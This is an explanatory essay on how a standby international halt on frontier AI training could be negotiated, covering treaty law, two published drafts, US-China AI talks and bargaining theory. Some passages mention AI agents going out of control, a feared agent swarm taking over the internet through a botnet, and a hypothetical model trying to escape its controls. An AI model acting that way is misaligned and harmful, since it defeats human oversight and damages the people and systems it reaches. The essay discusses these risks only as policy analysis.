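# Which terms of an international AI halt can be agreed before a crisis

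## What a standby AI halt is and where negotiations stand

A standby AI halt is an arrangement under which states agree in advance to stop their most advanced AI training if a defined danger appears. The treaty creating it, a standby halt agreement, would work somewhat like a defence pact, in which governments accept a duty in calm conditions and carry it out only if something happens. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, entered into force in 1949, and its members first invoked its promise of collective defence in 2001. No state has concluded a standby halt agreement, but researchers have published drafts, and the United States and China have held occasional official talks about AI risks since 2024.

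The trigger is the event, finding or decision that would activate the duty to stop. Activation is the moment that duty becomes binding. Covered training is the AI development that the agreement would stop or put under supervision.

For nearly every clause of such an agreement, drafters must choose between settling the terms now and leaving them open. Terms settled now rest on current knowledge of AI and may fit the eventual danger badly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) believe the terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted them at once, but warn that later advances in AI could make them less effective. Leaving terms open avoids this problem, but governments then have to negotiate them when time is shortest. American and Russian negotiators needed most of a year,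 from spring 2009 to April 2010, to agree on New START, even though it renewed limits on nuclear weapons that both sides had long experience of counting.

Leaving the whole matter until a crisis would also make a halt harder to achieve. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt depends on knowing where the important computer chips are, and that this gets more difficult as chips spread and more firms learn to make them. They also explain that one country cannot solve the problem by stopping alone. If the United States paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years.

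### What a halt would stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The language models behind today's chatbots and software agents consist of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, the developer's software has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The software then measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on tasks with graded results, such as writing working code. No programmer writes out the model's behaviour, and nobody can reliably tell from the finished weights how the model will act in situations unlike those in its training. People may therefore discover a dangerous ability only once the model exists.

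The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each fragment of text, so a model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion fragments, needs about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for this work, can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and in practice reaches perhaps half of that. One such chip would need more than 6,000 years for the run, while 25,000 could finish in about three months. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for sixteen, the chips alone would cost nearly $800 million. Newer chips are faster, but a run of this size still takes thousands, and they have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. There is a practical basis for thinking that states could check on one another, because projects like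 this need large sites, a great deal of electricity, and chips that few companies in the world can make.

Once activated, a halt would stop new training runs above a certain size. Smaller runs could continue, some under supervision. Existing models would stay in service, so a company could keep using a chatbot it already relied on. Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, is a different activity from training a new one, although both run on the same kind of chip.

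A limit on the size of training runs slows progress without ending it, because better algorithms extract more ability from the same amount of computation. Existing models can help find those algorithms, so training and use are not entirely separate. If a halt covered only large training runs, developers could continue to make progress by using the models they already had for AI research. To stop progress altogether, drafters would also have to restrict some research, which is much harder to define and observe than a data center.

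### Treaty terms and the two dates that matter

The general law of treaties, codified in the Vienna Convention of 1969, distinguishes between signing a treaty, consenting to be bound by it, and its entry into force. By signing, a state usually accepts the text as final and signals that it intends to join. Signing alone does not normally oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but the state must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. A state becomes a party once it has consented to be bound, most often by ratifying, and the treaty is in force for it. In the United States, ratifying a formal treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

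Entry into force is the date a treaty's obligations begin. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, such as ratification by a certain number of states or by certain named ones. An amendment changes the text later, and unless the treaty provides otherwise, it binds only the parties that accept it. A drafter who writes a poor term and plans to fix it by amendment is therefore relying on every important party to agree again, perhaps after one of them has found that the poor term suits it.

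A standby halt agreement adds activation to these steps. Between entry into force and activation, some duties could already apply, such as declaring large computing sites or admitting inspectors, while training continued as before. Activation might come years later or never. Much of the drafter's work is deciding what has to be in place before entry into force and what has to be in place before activation.

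### Two drafts

The more far-reaching of the two main drafts was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Its researchers hold that nobody knows how to make superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, safe. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, the first members of its executive council, with the aim of worldwide membership. The agreement would ban training runs above a fixed compute threshold, measured in FLOP, and place a band of smaller runs under supervision. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and keep all but small clusters in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. States that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions,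 and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. The halt could last for decades.

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set out a Conditional AI Safety Treaty based on a review of proposals published since 2023. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity's survival. Their treaty also sets a compute threshold, but crossing it would bring oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues chose measures that states could introduce immediately,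 within a structure that could change as research advanced.

Only the conditional treaty is a standby halt in the strict sense, because its oversight would apply from the start but its duty to stop would take effect only after a finding of danger. The MIRI ban would apply from adoption, without such a finding. Its drafters accept that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, but they argue that if leaders suddenly found that will, they would need a text ready to negotiate from and adopt quickly. This is a weaker kind of preparation, because a draft binds nobody and governments can reopen every line of it.

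The difference reflects a disagreement about warning. A conditional halt makes sense if signs of danger will appear early and clearly enough for institutes to find them and governments to act. Scher and colleagues doubt this. They write that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce dangerous abilities, and that a failure at a high enough level of ability might leave no chance to recover. If they are right, a halt that waits for proof could come too late. They acknowledge that their own design has political drawbacks: it gives up benefits from better AI, surrenders the American lead, risks exposing secrets to inspectors and imposes costs on industry from the first day. A conditional treaty postpones the largest of these drawbacks, which may be its main attraction for a government that is unsure about the danger.

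### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most of the pressure for such agreements came from outside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of those companies signed a letter to ask for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Because such a capacity might never be used, their request was closer to the standby idea than a demand for an immediate stop would have been.

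The heads of the companies went further in September. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 12 September that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown. An Anthropic employee had publicly resigned that week, warning of possible doom, and Congress was already agitated about an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents had gone out of control. Amodei thought the incident could have been far worse. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, agreed that the industry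 should slow down.

Amodei wanted a slower pace and added that "progress will still seem fast". He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, then asked for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. These requests conflict if the goal is a halt that China joins, because a chip ban is meant to keep China behind, and a country that is behind has reason to suspect that a halt would keep it there.

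The White House objected to the calls, as did David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. Later that month, when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Another venture capitalist, Chamath Palihapitiya, accused Amodei of trying to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A self-interested warning can still be true, but self-interest is a reason to look at the companies' conduct as well as their essays, and that record is mixed. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic, as Berkowitz noted, had wavered on whether slowing down alone was worthwhile. If a company will stop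 only when its rivals do, governments would need to coordinate the halt.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The present talks date from May 2026, when Trump visited China and he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the agreement afterwards. The first exchange followed in September. It was part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), so the two countries are discussing AI alongside tariffs, at least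 at this early stage.

Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September gave the talks a more regular form. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI. It provides for a standing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet had the same two elements but used "super intelligence" where the Chinese text had "AI". Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, was more cautious, noting that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

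On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result, which Bessent announced the next day, was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week later.

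Other accounts of Shenzhen do not quite match. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but did not specify them. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on AI. It reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination against safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's remarks describe a separate November session of the dialogue. The guardrails are best treated as unconfirmed until a text appears.

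Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction, arguing in remarks carried by AsiaOne that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes its lead keeps it safe will want a lot in return for a halt that gives up that lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

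None of this is a halt agreement, because neither government has committed to stop any training or allow inspections of its computing sites. A standby halt could most readily use the incident channel, since news of a danger in one country would have to reach the other before the two could respond together. Each government has agreed to alert the other to serious AI incidents, but so far neither has publicly defined which incidents are serious.

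## What bargaining theory says about settling terms early

Negotiators may leave a term such as "serious incident" undefined because they ran out of time or because they have good reasons to. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) sets out such reasons systematically. It assumes that states write agreements to advance their own interests, that negotiating takes time and resources, and that governments dislike risk. If so, treaties differ because the problems they address differ, and anyone who understands the problem should be able to predict roughly which clauses states will choose.

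Koremenos and colleagues describe agreements by five features. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the agreement covers. Centralisation is how far a single body carries out common tasks, such as collecting information or judging disputes. Control is how members make joint decisions, including who holds a veto. Flexibility is how the agreement allows for new circumstances, either by letting one state depart from the rules temporarily or by letting all the parties rewrite them.

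Four kinds of problem are meant to explain these choices. States have a distribution problem when they prefer different deals, though several would be better than none. They have an enforcement problem when each is tempted to cheat on a deal that benefits everyone. The third problem is the number of states and the inequalities between them, and the fourth is uncertainty. A halt would involve all four. For example, the United States and China might both prefer a joint stop to a race and still disagree about where to set the compute threshold, and each would gain by training in secret while the other complied.

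The theory includes sixteen conjectures based on these problems, called conjectures because they were not derived formally. The ten below concern flexibility, centralisation and control. Eight other studies in the same issue of *International Organization* each checked the conjectures relevant to their material. The last column shows how many studies supported each conjecture, including those that did so with reservations.

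| Feature | What states should choose | Studies in support |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | More, when they know less about the state of the world | 5 of 5 |
| Flexibility | More, when the distribution problem is more severe | 3 of 4 |
| Flexibility | Less, when more states take part | 1 of 1 |
| Centralisation | More, when they are less sure of one another's behaviour | 2 of 3 |
| Centralisation | More, when they know less about the state of the world | 2 of 3 |
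| Centralisation | More, when more states take part | 2 of 2 |
| Centralisation | More, when the enforcement problem is more severe | 3 of 4 |
| Control | Less for each state, when more states take part | 0 of 1 |
| Control | More unequal, when contributions are more unequal | 1 of 1 |
| Control | More power for each state to block decisions, when they know less about the state of the world | 2 of 2 |

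The option to renegotiate protects governments against bad initial terms. A government that might be stuck with a badly chosen compute threshold for decades may refuse to sign, but it may accept the threshold for now if it can reopen the number later. The option also helps when the parties disagree about who gains, because whoever does worse out of the first bargain can try to improve it. But renegotiation gets harder as the number of parties grows. The forty or so countries in a typical commodity agreement renegotiate far less often than the G7 countries do on monetary matters. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore rely on periodic renegotiation, but a worldwide one would probably need a standing body with the power to adjust the threshold.

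All four reasons for centralising apply strongly to a halt. Training is hard to observe from outside, knowledge of the danger is scattered among companies, a halt eventually needs many members, and the reward for cheating could be enormous. But states are reluctant to give up authority. They most readily accept a body that only gathers and shares information, as the International Monetary Fund does with figures on members' payments. Even the World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves punishment to the injured country, which it authorises to retaliate within set limits.

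According to the conjectures on control, countries that contribute most expect the most say, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council did, and cautious governments want to be able to block decisions whose consequences they cannot foresee. The United States and China would both have grounds to demand a veto over activation, but that would let the country whose own project had caused the alarm prevent the halt. One way around this is to centralise the assessment of the danger and leave the decision with governments, since the two can vary independently. This still leaves open who should hold the residual decision rights, the power to decide what the text does not settle.

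The other six conjectures deal with membership and scope. One is that states add issues to an agreement when they disagree over how to share the gains, so that a country that loses on one issue can win on another. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Bargaining theory distinguishes three things a government may not know, and each needs a different clause in the agreement. The first is the state of the world, which for a halt means how dangerous the next model will be, how much a stop would cost, and whether a given threshold would cover the dangerous projects. Neither side knows these things, so both could gain from joint research and a right to revise the terms as evidence comes in.

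A government may also be unsure what the other side is doing, and in particular whether it is training AI in secret. The remedy is a central source of information, such as an inspectorate, which can also judge whether an apparent breach was deliberate. Without that judgment, one country may retaliate against the other's honest mistake. Flexible terms would not help a government detect secret training, because a review conference every two years would not reveal a hidden data centre, and looser rules might make cheating harder to recognise.

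The last kind concerns preferences. American officials may wonder whether China wants a halt for safety or in order to catch up, and Chinese officials may suspect that Washington wants to freeze its lead. Promises do little to settle these doubts, because an insincere government can make them as easily as a sincere one. Accepting a burdensome requirement is more informative, since a state that intends to cheat will be less willing to meet it. Koremenos and colleagues observe that a state's willingness to accept international inspection reveals something about its goals before inspectors have found anything. Opening computing sites to inspection while training is still legal would therefore be useful evidence of a state's intentions.

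In practice the three occur together. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that a model has tried to escape its controls. American officials would have to ask whether the finding was sound, whether the laboratory had really stopped, and whether Beijing was exaggerating the danger to slow down American companies. A clause that addressed only one of those doubts would leave the other two unresolved.

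### Why an exit should have a price

An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) used a mathematical model to show how such a clause can help an agreement last, even though it might seem to weaken the promise. In the model, two governments repeatedly decide whether to keep their trade barriers low. Each does best if it raises its barriers while the other keeps its own low, and worst if the reverse happens. Both are better off if they both keep barriers low than if they both raise them. Governments that expect to deal with each other again can overcome this prisoner's dilemma by threatening to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats.

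Rosendorff and Milner then add domestic politics. In each period, firms press their government for protection, and nobody can predict how hard they will press. The government can resist most of the time, but eventually the pressure becomes so great that giving in is worth more to it than all future cooperation, and the agreement collapses.

Now suppose the agreement has an escape clause that lets a government raise barriers openly, pay a penalty and return to good standing. To use invented numbers, say that future cooperation is worth 8 to the government and the penalty is 3. If raising barriers this year would gain it 2, it complies. If the gain would be 5, or even 50, it uses the clause, because breaking the agreement would bring the same gain but lose it 8 instead of 3. If the penalty were 12, which is more than it would lose by breaking the agreement, it would never use the clause, and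 the agreement would be as brittle as before. If there were no penalty, it would use the clause whenever raising barriers was convenient. The best penalty lies in between. Nobody has to force the government to pay, because it wants to keep its partner, so an international body need only confirm the payment.

The history of trade rules fits this fairly well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They preferred anti-dumping duties, which were less burdensome, and used them more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. When negotiators created the WTO, they made the main clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years.

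Rosendorff and Milner found that, unlike many trade agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and most of the SALT agreements have no clause allowing temporary suspension, although some let a party withdraw after giving notice. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. If that is the whole reason, a halt should have an escape clause, because AI companies and their investors are at least as well organised as steel producers. But another reason may be that some breaches cannot be undone. A tariff stops protecting an industry soon after the government lifts it, whereas a model trained during a one-year exemption still exists afterwards. A fee would not restore the balance unless the country also stopped using the model, and other countries would struggle to check that it had kept no copy.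 Paid exemptions seem more suitable for a halt's lesser duties, such as deadlines for registering chips, than for the ban on large training runs.

### What the tests found

*Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), the closing article of the journal issue, reports that nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the conjectures and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them. The main failure was the conjecture that states would keep membership small when cheating was tempting. All three studies that examined this found otherwise. One reason is that excluding a state can defeat an agreement's purpose. An agreement to clean up a river will not work if it leaves out the upstream country that is polluting it. Similarly, leaving China out of a halt because it might cheat would do nothing to stop Chinese training.

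Case studies are a weak test of a theory if scholars pick cases that suit it, so Koremenos also worked with random samples. In an early sample of 149 agreements, 24 per cent of the human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 per cent of the economic ones. Koremenos and colleagues used this sample to answer a critic, Alexander Wendt, who had expected states to want rigid rules on moral subjects such as human rights. The economic figure seems hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all trade agreements contain escape clauses, although trade is only part of the economic category.

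For the larger project, *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos drew agreements at random from economics, the environment, human rights and security. Each agreement was coded for its underlying problems, and could have several. About half the agreements provided for settling disputes, but fewer than a third of the environmental ones did, compared with about twice that share of the human rights ones. The typical agreement had a fixed duration. In a separate statistical test on a random sample from all four areas, states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when uncertainty was high, and less likely when doing so was burdensome.

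This is reasonable evidence that states choose clauses to suit their problems, but weaker evidence about which clauses work, because the 2001 project deliberately excluded effectiveness. The larger sample also comes from agreements that states submitted to the United Nations, so it omits failed negotiations, the outcome that the drafter of a halt has most reason to worry about.

### Bargaining before or after the winners are known

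An agreement can be hard to reach because it will last a long time. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that the same conditions can make enforcement easier and agreement harder. When governments care a great deal about the future, cheating is less attractive because they have more to lose. But the terms also matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for the version it prefers. If a favourable clause is worth $1 billion a year, it is worth about $5 billion over a five-year treaty and $30 billion over a thirty-year one, and a government will hold out longer for the larger sum. On this argument, a halt that might last for decades, like the one in the MIRI draft, would lead to very hard bargaining.

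Shorter or revisable terms and escape clauses reduce the stakes, but they also allow hold-up, in which one party waits until another has made an irreversible investment and then demands better terms. A country that had already moved its chips into monitored sites would be exposed to this at every renegotiation.

The case for settling terms early is that if governments cannot predict future shocks, they do not know whom a term will favour and have less reason to fight over it. Rosendorff and Milner make this argument about treaties, applying an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Governments do know a good deal about themselves, so "veil of uncertainty" is a better name for their situation.

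The two arguments are compatible. Fearon's effect depends on each side knowing which version of a term it wants. If neither government can tell whether a high or a low threshold would suit it in ten years, a long duration gives it little reason to hold out for either. But a long duration might also make a cautious government refuse both, so the veil works best combined with some flexibility.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI by about six months. If a halt began tomorrow, there would be very little uncertainty about which country it favored, because American companies would keep the better models and both governments know it. Rosendorff and Milner modeled two identical countries and left unequal ones for later work, so their result offers little reassurance about this case.

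A standby agreement should be easier to settle because nobody knows when it will be activated, which makes it harder to predict whom its terms will favour. A six-month lead today is a poor guide to who will be ahead in five years, and a worse one to whose laboratory will have the accident. This advantage mostly disappears if governments expect the danger within a year, as Amodei's warning in September implied they should. It also shrinks if American officials are confident that chip controls will preserve their lead. The uncertainty is also greater for some terms than for others. Both governments can work out whom a compute threshold would hurt today, but neither can easily tell who would benefit if a scientific panel had ten days rather than twenty to assess an incident. Procedures of that kind should be easier to settle early than limits on particular projects.

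The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, shows what can happen as uncertainty falls. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010) traces the negotiations from 1995 to 2001 through meeting records, government papers and interviews. Before Kyoto, governments were unsure how severe warming would be and what it would cost to prevent. They agreed on flexible means of cutting emissions and on targets that they could renegotiate for each five-year period. Several accepted demanding targets. The United States agreed to cut emissions to 7 per cent below 1990 levels and Canada to 6 per cent below, although both worried about the cost.

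The Kyoto Protocol left important details open, including how much credit countries would get for carbon absorbed by forests. By the time negotiators returned to these in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, new studies had made it clearer which countries would pay most. Those countries now wanted flexibility mainly to reduce their own costs. They also had more leverage, because the treaty could enter into force only if countries producing 55 per cent of the industrialised world's emissions ratified it, and the United States, with 36 per cent, had just pulled out. The treaty would now be very hard to bring into force without Japan, Canada and Russia. Russia threatened not to ratify and got its forest allowance raised from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The concessions on forests and farmland cut the average reduction required from 5.2 per cent to about 2 per cent.

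For a halt, this is an argument against leaving costly details until after signature, particularly if entry into force depends on a few large countries. But settling terms early is not always enough. The United States had its Kyoto target in 1997 and abandoned it anyway. Terms agreed before countries know who will lose from them must still be tolerable to the losers once they find out.

### Objections to the theory

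Thompson also argues from Kyoto that finding uncertainty and flexibility together does not prove that one caused the other, because almost every international issue involves some uncertainty and almost every treaty has some flexibility. Someone who looked only at the texts would have counted the 2001 changes as a success for the theory, but bargaining power and national costs explain them better. Random samples have the same problem, because they too consist of finished texts.

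Duffield's *The Limits of 'Rational Design'* (2003) criticises the framework more broadly. Most of the original case studies dealt with economics, and nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two studies or fewer. The scholars often recorded uncertainty only as present or absent, even though the conjectures are about its degree. Koremenos's later samples largely answer the complaint about the choice of cases.

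The dispute about power is harder to resolve. Koremenos and colleagues wrote in 2001 that existing formal models did not treat power convincingly, and that leaving it out need not distort their results, since powerful states are not obviously more or less uncertain than weak ones. Duffield replies that power helps determine how severe the distribution and enforcement problems are. He seems to be right about a halt. The American lead and American influence over chip supply are a large part of what the two countries would be bargaining about, so it makes little sense to treat the distribution problem as separate from power.

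Wendt also objected that the theory treats uncertainty as risk, meaning it assumes governments can list the possible outcomes and attach a probability to each. Koremenos and colleagues accept the criticism but reply that negotiators develop a shared understanding of a problem before states build elaborate institutions to deal with it, as happened in the early years of the climate talks. Governments do not yet have a shared understanding of advanced AI, which is a reason to start a joint assessment well before anyone tries to write a detailed trigger.

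The most important limit for a halt, though, appears in a footnote. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states usually value future dealings enough to cooperate, and they set aside crises in which immediate incentives outweigh longer-term considerations. Activation could easily come during such a crisis. A government might believe that its own laboratory, or its rival's, was weeks away from a decisive advantage, and care much more about the next month than about decades of good relations. In the earlier example, the value of future cooperation would fall from 8 towards zero, and any penalty small enough for the government to accept would be too small to restrain it.

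The theory is therefore a better guide to the standby period, when governments still expect to need one another, than to the moment of activation. Shared fear might make governments more cooperative at activation, but we can't tell from a theory that excludes crises. Drafters would be safer assuming that any step a government could benefit from refusing during a crisis has to be complete before it. This applies most clearly to locating chips. A country can promise to reveal its large computing sites after an alarm, but by then it may have a reason to hide one.

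## Who decides what the text leaves open

Even if governments completed every such step before a crisis, their agreement would still have gaps, because negotiators cannot foresee some events. Scher and colleagues wrote their training limits with deep learning in mind, the method behind today's models. They accept that the parties would probably have to update the agreement if researchers found another method that needed far fewer chips.

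Other events are easy to foresee but hard to define. Most people in the field expect AI systems to do more AI research, for example, but it is hard to specify when useful automation becomes dangerous. The basic vocabulary is also unsettled. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence", the White House's term in the September agreement with China, is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The MIRI drafters use the word for something much narrower. A ban on superintelligence might therefore cover a few future systems or every chatbot, depending on whose definition applied.

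The parties can also describe some facts that they cannot prove to a third party, such as an arbitrator. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that ability. The draft therefore includes a presumption that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors can prove such a breach by counting chips and operations. The presumption does not apply if somebody trains a dangerous model within the limits.

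More drafting would fill only some of these gaps, but drafters can decide who will fill the rest. The MIRI draft is long, but it still leaves the precise definitions of AI chips and chip-making equipment to annexes, and its drafters describe their thresholds as guesses. They point out that the negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left the details of inspections to each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

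### Why the right to fill gaps matters in advance

Economists call an agreement that does not cover every situation an incomplete contract. Until the 1980s, their formal models dealt only with complete contracts. In 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart tried to work out why a firm would buy another firm instead of signing a contract with it. As Hart (2017) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, they realised that the critical question was who holds the residual decision right, which is the right to decide matters the contract leaves out. They argued that owning an asset means holding this right, so the owner decides how to use the asset wherever no contract specifies the use.

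Hart's example is a power plant next to a coal mine. The two firms sign a long-term contract for coal, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. A decade later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract does not forbid it. In this situation, called hold-up, the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, and the plant's owner will probably pay because bringing coal from another mine would cost even more.

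Before building, the plant's owner cannot predict a quarrel about ash, but can predict that there will be some quarrel and that the mine's owner will be in the stronger bargaining position. The plant's owner may therefore choose a site midway between several mines, although this raises the cost of transporting coal for as long as the plant runs. In Grossman and Hart's 1986 model, and in Hart and John Moore's 1990 extension of it, the later renegotiation goes smoothly and the plant gets the right coal. All the waste comes from investments that people avoided because they expected someone else to take the benefit.

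Buying the mine would protect the plant's owner, who could then order cleaner coal. But a mine manager with an idea for cutting costs would need the new owner's permission, and might have to give up part of the gain to get it, so she would have less reason to look for such ideas. Giving one side the residual right encourages that side to invest and discourages the other, so the right should go to the side whose investment matters more.

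This reasoning applies only to investments that a contract cannot specify. If the plant's location were the only issue, the mine's owner could pay the plant's owner in advance to build next door. A clause requiring the plant to install a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently is harder to write.

### The country that opens its data centres first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual inspection of data centres would be worth a combined 100 to two countries. Country A admits inspectors first and loses 40 through exposed secrets and alterations to its buildings, which it cannot recover by sending the inspectors home. Country B has promised to open its "equivalent" sites, but the text leaves open whether these include military sites or chips that B's companies rent abroad. In practice B decides whether they do, because it controls its own territory and companies.

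If the two governments had settled B's duties beforehand, they could have split the net gain of 60 equally, 30 each. Once A has opened its sites, it cannrecover the 40 it gave up to do so, and the two bargain over the whole 100. An equal split now leaves A with a net 10 and B with 50. If B uses its control to obtain 70, A receives 30 and is 10 worse off than if it had done nothing. A government that foresees this will keep its data centres closed, and the two countries will miss the joint gain of 60.

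A could insist on settling B's duties first. It could also open its sites in four stages and wait at each stage for B to do the same, so that only about 10 is at risk at any time. Or it could ask for the right to decide which sites are equivalent, but then B would hesitate, because A might keep adding sites to the list. Both countries have to invest heavily, so neither is a good choice to hold that right alone.

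In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), company employees called in July for the development of tools for slowing AI research. Free-riding is a bigger obstacle to developing these tools than hold-up. If one country pays for a method of checking what chips are doing, others can use it for free, so each may wait for somebody else to do the work. Shared funding, through the international effort that the employees want the US government to support, would help. Hold-up becomes a risk when a country installs the tools in its own data centres, because it then depends on what others do in return. Research funding will not remove that risk if the other side's duties are still open.

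### From firms to states

Cooley and Spruyt, in *Contracting States* (2009), use incomplete contracts to explain how governments share or transfer parts of their sovereignty. A country that hosts a foreign military base, for example, usually keeps the residual rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the agreement does not cover. Spruyt, in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America* (2009), argues that these rights can matter more in negotiations than military strength. The United States was far more powerful than Uzbekistan, but Uzbekistan held the residual rights over the American base there, and it expelled the Americans in July 2005 after Russia had offered a security relationship that would interfere less in its internal affairs.

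Spruyt expects incomplete agreements to last if they bring lasting joint gains or if the parties have no alternative partners. The United States and China could not get an effective halt by signing with anyone else, which is encouraging. But either could return to racing, which would become more attractive to a country that thought it was about to win.

Other governments will not sign if they expect the holder of the residual right to abuse it, so the holder has to find a convincing way to restrain itself. Small states in particular will want powerful ones to hand the right to a third party, which may then enlarge its own role. Spruyt cites political scientist Simon Hix's work on the European Parliament, which used its freedom to interpret the rules to gain more power than many member states had intended.

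Economists have applied the same ideas to trade. In *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (2011), Maggi summarises a model, developed with Henrik Horn and Robert Staiger, in which each policy and circumstance an agreement covers makes it harder to negotiate. Governments may then do best to limit tariffs and leave domestic subsidies unrestricted, for instance if subsidies are a poor substitute for tariffs or if the countries trade little. As trade grows, unrestricted subsidies do more harm. This may explain why WTO members restricted subsidies that the older GATT rules had not covered.

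The drafters of a halt face a similar choice between limiting only training runs and also limiting research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that is right, research is a good substitute for computation, and the trade model gives little support for leaving research out of the halt.

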